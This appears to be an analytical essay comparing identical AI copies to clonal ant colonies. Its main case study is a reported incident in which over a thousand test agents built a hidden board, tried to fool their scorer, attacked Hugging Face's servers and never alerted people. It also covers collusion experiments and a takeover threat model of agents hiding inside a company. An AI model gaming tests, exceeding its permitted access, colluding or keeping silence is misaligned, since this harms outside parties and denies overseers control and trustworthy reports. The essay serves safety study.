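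A message that persuades one copy to ignore its instructions will probably also work on other copies in similar contexts, just as an infection can spread easily among bees with one father. But variety does not always help. Suppose that each of five different models independently has a 20% chance of being vulnerable to a trick. The chance that all five are vulnerable is about 0.03%, and the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 67%. With five copies of one model, both chances are about 20%. Variety is good protection against losing everything at once, but a mixed population may be less safe if an attacker needs to compromise only one member, for example to steal a password they all use.

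People can also make use of sameness. A developer that finds a fault in one copy knows where to look for it in the others, and can correct them all by training a new version and retiring the old one. If copies did try to seize power, a defence that stopped one might stop thousands. Nothing comparable would work on a wild ant colony, because nobody can retrain its members.

Because the copies are identical, a developer can learn a lot about a million of them by testing a few, but only in the situations it tests. Running another thousand copies in the same situation adds little except a better estimate of how much their behavior varies by chance. If the model behaves badly only in situations that no test included, all the copies may pass.

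A good record can therefore mislead us more about copies than about people. A bank with 10,000 human employees will probably catch a few stealing every year, since people differ in honesty and in what tempts them. Its managers learn from these cases and improve security. With 10,000 copies of one model, the bank might go years without a theft. But if a new situation inclined the model to steal, and many copies met it in the same week, the bank could face hundreds of thefts before it had learned from one. The copies could be less inclined to seek power on average than the people, yet their worst week could be much more dangerous.

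### Coordinating without messages

Being identical might also let copies act together without communicating. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the agents kept colluding after they lost their private channel, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents played a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from whoever charges least. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, 10, so ordinary competition should have pushed their prices down towards 10.

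The agents did not need identical weights to avoid this. Suppose that $n$ sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit $\Pi$ in each round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of $\Pi$ once, but then the others cut their prices and nobody earns anything. If the probability of another round is always $\delta$, keeping the high price is at least as profitable when

$$\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \geq \Pi, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

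Three sellers need a probability of at least two thirds, and eight need at least seven eighths. Human sellers can follow this reasoning too, if they can see one another's prices. The researchers report no comparison with sellers running on different companies' models, so we can't tell whether sameness made collusion easier.

The branch names are better evidence that copies could coordinate without observing anything. If the 30 agents had been trying to choose the same name without consulting one another, 18 would have succeeded on the first attempt. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Copies working for different customers, unable to communicate, might likewise look for notes in the same public place or treat the same event as a signal to act. They would have to want to coordinate and expect other copies to reason the same way, and there was little sign of such stable trust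 in Long and Teplica's games.

Predictability also gives people an advantage. If one copy can predict another because they share weights, a developer with those weights often can too. The developer can give a fresh copy the same context as the copy they are worried about and see what it does, hundreds of times if necessary. This is harder if the context includes weeks of work or live websites that have since changed, and the fresh copy might realise it is being tested.

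Sameness is a hindrance when the members need to make different choices. Suppose that 30 copies must share out 30 jobs without communicating. If they all pick the job that seems most important, 29 jobs remain undone. If each picks at random, the expected share of jobs that nobody picks is

$$\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{30} \approx 36\%,$$

or about 11 jobs. But if an operator gives each copy a different number from 1 to 30, and every copy expects the others to take the job that matches their number, they can do all 30. A small difference in context is enough, because the copies' sameness lets them rely on one another to follow the same rule.

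### What different contexts can restore

Outside the laboratory, copies have different users and memories, so their contexts are rarely as similar as those of Anthropic's 30 agents. Anthropic therefore expects more varied behaviour, especially as other companies' models will also be present. It still expects many agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would.

Instructions can increase the variety somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, for 12 topics and 15 models. One version, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, made the answers much more varied by most of their numerical measures. Among answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. Yet the wording changed more than the ideas did, since the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0,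 which could easily have been chance.

Even that change happened only because someone asked for it. Anthropic's agents still built bad games when they had fixed roles, perhaps because the copies all had the same poor sense of what makes a game enjoyable. In the conflict over programming languages, the copies had incompatible instructions but often used the same tactics against one another.

Different contexts therefore seem to vary copies' tasks more than their weaknesses. Similarly, workers in a clonal ant colony can divide labour by age and circumstances, but because they are genetically alike, they are likely to be vulnerable to the same diseases. A copy that reviews another's program may well find some faults, but it is likely to miss the kinds of fault that the model never learned to recognise, for the same reason that the other copy made them.

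Operators who want more independent judgement could give the review to a person, to a conventional testing program or to another model trained on different data. These options cost more and may be slower, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that another language model will not always be very different.

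## The Hugging Face incident as a test of the comparison

In Anthropic's experiments, researchers brought the agents together and gave them a forum. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents found each other and organised themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Several hundred of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents were organised. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved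 in the attack, do most of the reading. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to get the string. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass, and much of what they did together was an attempt to mislead the automated scorer they expected to check their work.

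About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

### The shared board

The board began when one agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help in a software store that all the agents used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent did not realise what it had started, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Similarly, an ant laying a scent trail does not need to know how many others will follow it. The board was a form of stigmergy, because messages stayed where later agents would find them.

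These messages could say far more than a scent. Wijk and colleagues used software to sort the traffic from 7 to 13 July.

| Kind of item | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as assignments, plans and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

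The table leaves out about 75,000 entries that the software couldn't sort, most of them probably fragments of files. Even so, the agents seem to have used the board much more to share what they knew than to give orders.

The founder's first request contained almost no context, yet other agents understood it at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest they understood it because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the population was close to one of identical copies. Nobody has repeated the test with a more varied population, so we can't tell how much the agents' similarity helped.

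### Coordinators and delegation

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research, a kind of handover that ants don't have.

The successor decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, though its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. The agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

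No ant assigns work to another in this way. But other agents made about 90% of the assignments on the board, so the successor was not in overall command. The attack on Hugging Face had its own coordinators, and the successor played only a small part in organising it.

The attack's growth looks more like ants recruiting one another to food. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent confirmed that it worked, much as an ant checks the food before adding to a trail, and told the rest. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, participation rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

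The investigators also used software to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, but the labels suggest that most agents joined because the attack looked useful to them, not because a leader told them to.

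### Duplicated work and conflicts

The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Two agents even came up with the idea of a personal mailbox separately, about five hours apart. Nobody posted in the first mailbox, but other agents used the second and the practice spread. One would expect copies in similar situations to have the same ideas, as when 18 agents in Anthropic's experiment chose the same branch name.

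The agents appointed owners for shared files and posted notices such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid getting in each other's way. In one team, the owner of an important file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered in time. A third agent found that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD notice, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

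The agents also had trouble knowing who had written what. Argentine ants can recognise one another by inherited cues, but any agent could post on the board under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began attaching cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had done so, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

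These conflicts were mild compared with the sabotage among the Claude copies that had incompatible instructions. On the board, a trick that worked for one agent would probably have worked for the others too, so an agent lost little by sharing it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Others looked for volunteers to do so, preferably agents with little budget left. Many volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen the answer in a way the rules did not allow. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were perhaps already "near zero" and that sacrifice was "rational". Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours, and a recruiter told it that the result would "save hundreds".

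An agent that had proposed one type of experiment planned to try it too. Minutes before submitting its answer, it cancelled its part because it decided that the others would learn too little to justify the risk to its own task. The agents' willingness to help therefore had limits, and they seem to have been most willing when they had little to lose. Hamilton's rule also favors helping when the helper loses little, but that rule doesn't apply to copies.

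Wijk and colleagues saw only a few explicit trades and no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. The o1-mini agents in the public goods game were much less generous, and training may explain the difference. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach objectives together. Mynavi News' *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the habit of working together may have carried over to a test where the agents were supposed to work alone. The METR and Redwood investigators did not test this explanation.

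The psychologist Morris (2026) suggests in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that such agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. The promises, vetoes and pressure on volunteers seem more human than insect-like, perhaps because the models learned from human writing.

### How much the organisation achieved

One question OpenAI and the investigators agreed on was whether different instances had collaborated significantly. Wijk and colleagues answer that the board played a critical role, because it let agents share discoveries and coordinate multi-step plans. They think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't learn anything about the scoring that followed, but it could arrange for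 other agents to learn something about it.

However, by 13 July the group had found no general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The whole project also seems to have rested on a mistake. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days trying to get round it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed on the first night.

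Agents did correct some smaller errors on the board. Their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent claimed on very little evidence to know when the next wave would come. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly said so. A belief about the scorer was much harder to test because agents stopped running before they could see their results. In this case, having a thousand similar agents work on the problem seems to have spread the mistake instead of exposing it.

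More recent results are mixed. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes 50 agents, apparently all running on GPT-6.1 Sol, that had three hours to build a civilisation in the game. The colony never thrived, and four of the agents spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of fertiliser.

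### Refusing and reporting

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but few stopped because of these doubts. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to join the attack. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it accepted the veto.

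None of the agents told a person what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that all of them would keep silent would have been

$$0.99^{1200} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about six in a million. Either each agent was much less than 1% likely to report, or the agents' choices were far from independent, and both may be true. A large number of copies therefore gave OpenAI no protection against a conspiracy. Some of the agents that considered reporting thought that it wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Developers could do something about the second problem by giving every agent a way to raise an alarm.

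The silence does not show that copies in general would join such an attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the board. The transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators came mainly from agents that had used it, so they don't show how many of the rest failed to find the board and how many found it but stayed away.

### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents' control ended the runs, but they do not know what. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, so we can't tell how well the remaining agents could have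 managed without their coordinators if the work had been going well. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers and could not replace those that had stopped, though a developer could have.

Stopping the agents from using boards was harder than stopping the agents themselves. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the software store, but agents were leaving each other messages again two days later. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) counts three such communities at OpenAI over about three months, the last of which took over part of the company's systems. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover that takeover.

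In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts that self-described OpenAI agents left on a small German wiki. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. If so, similar models in similar situations can repeatedly invent much the same way of organising themselves, without inheriting it from earlier agents.

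### How close this was to a takeover

Two days after the investigation came out, Cotra gave her own opinion in a post on her blog, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She stressed that she was not speaking for METR or the other investigators.

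On 30 August she added that the takeover she had in mind would begin inside an AI company. She expects that within about six months the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation on a company's computers. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. The six-month estimate covers only setting up the operation. She also pointed out that the agents in July had not tried very hard to avoid notice.

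Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so Cotra's "more than 50%" expresses a feeling about how quickly things are changing. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks that the hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He thinks it differed in that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Both missing elements concern inclination. Whether Cotra's estimate seems reasonable or much too high depends partly on how easy one thinks they would be to add.

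Others think the agents were merely pursuing their task. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), a Hungarian reconstruction, blames human design errors, training that taught agents never to give up, and a false belief the agents shared. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* holds that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but doubts they will be enough for more capable agents.

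Some figures from OpenAI, reported by Mynavi News, support this reading. Before the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The 22% figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 30 to 40% of tasks were impossible, unless models had already passed some of the impossible tasks by unintended means. The agents that organised seem to have been mainly those with no honest way to succeed, so fewer broken tasks might have meant a much smaller board.

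This reading is probably right about the agents' goals, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because instrumental convergence predicts that agents pursuing other tasks will gather resources and access. Of the 100 agents whose motives the software examined, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. One agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers.

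However, the interest in access seems to have depended on the test. The successor hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it was supposed to break into. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it apparently lost interest in the attack.
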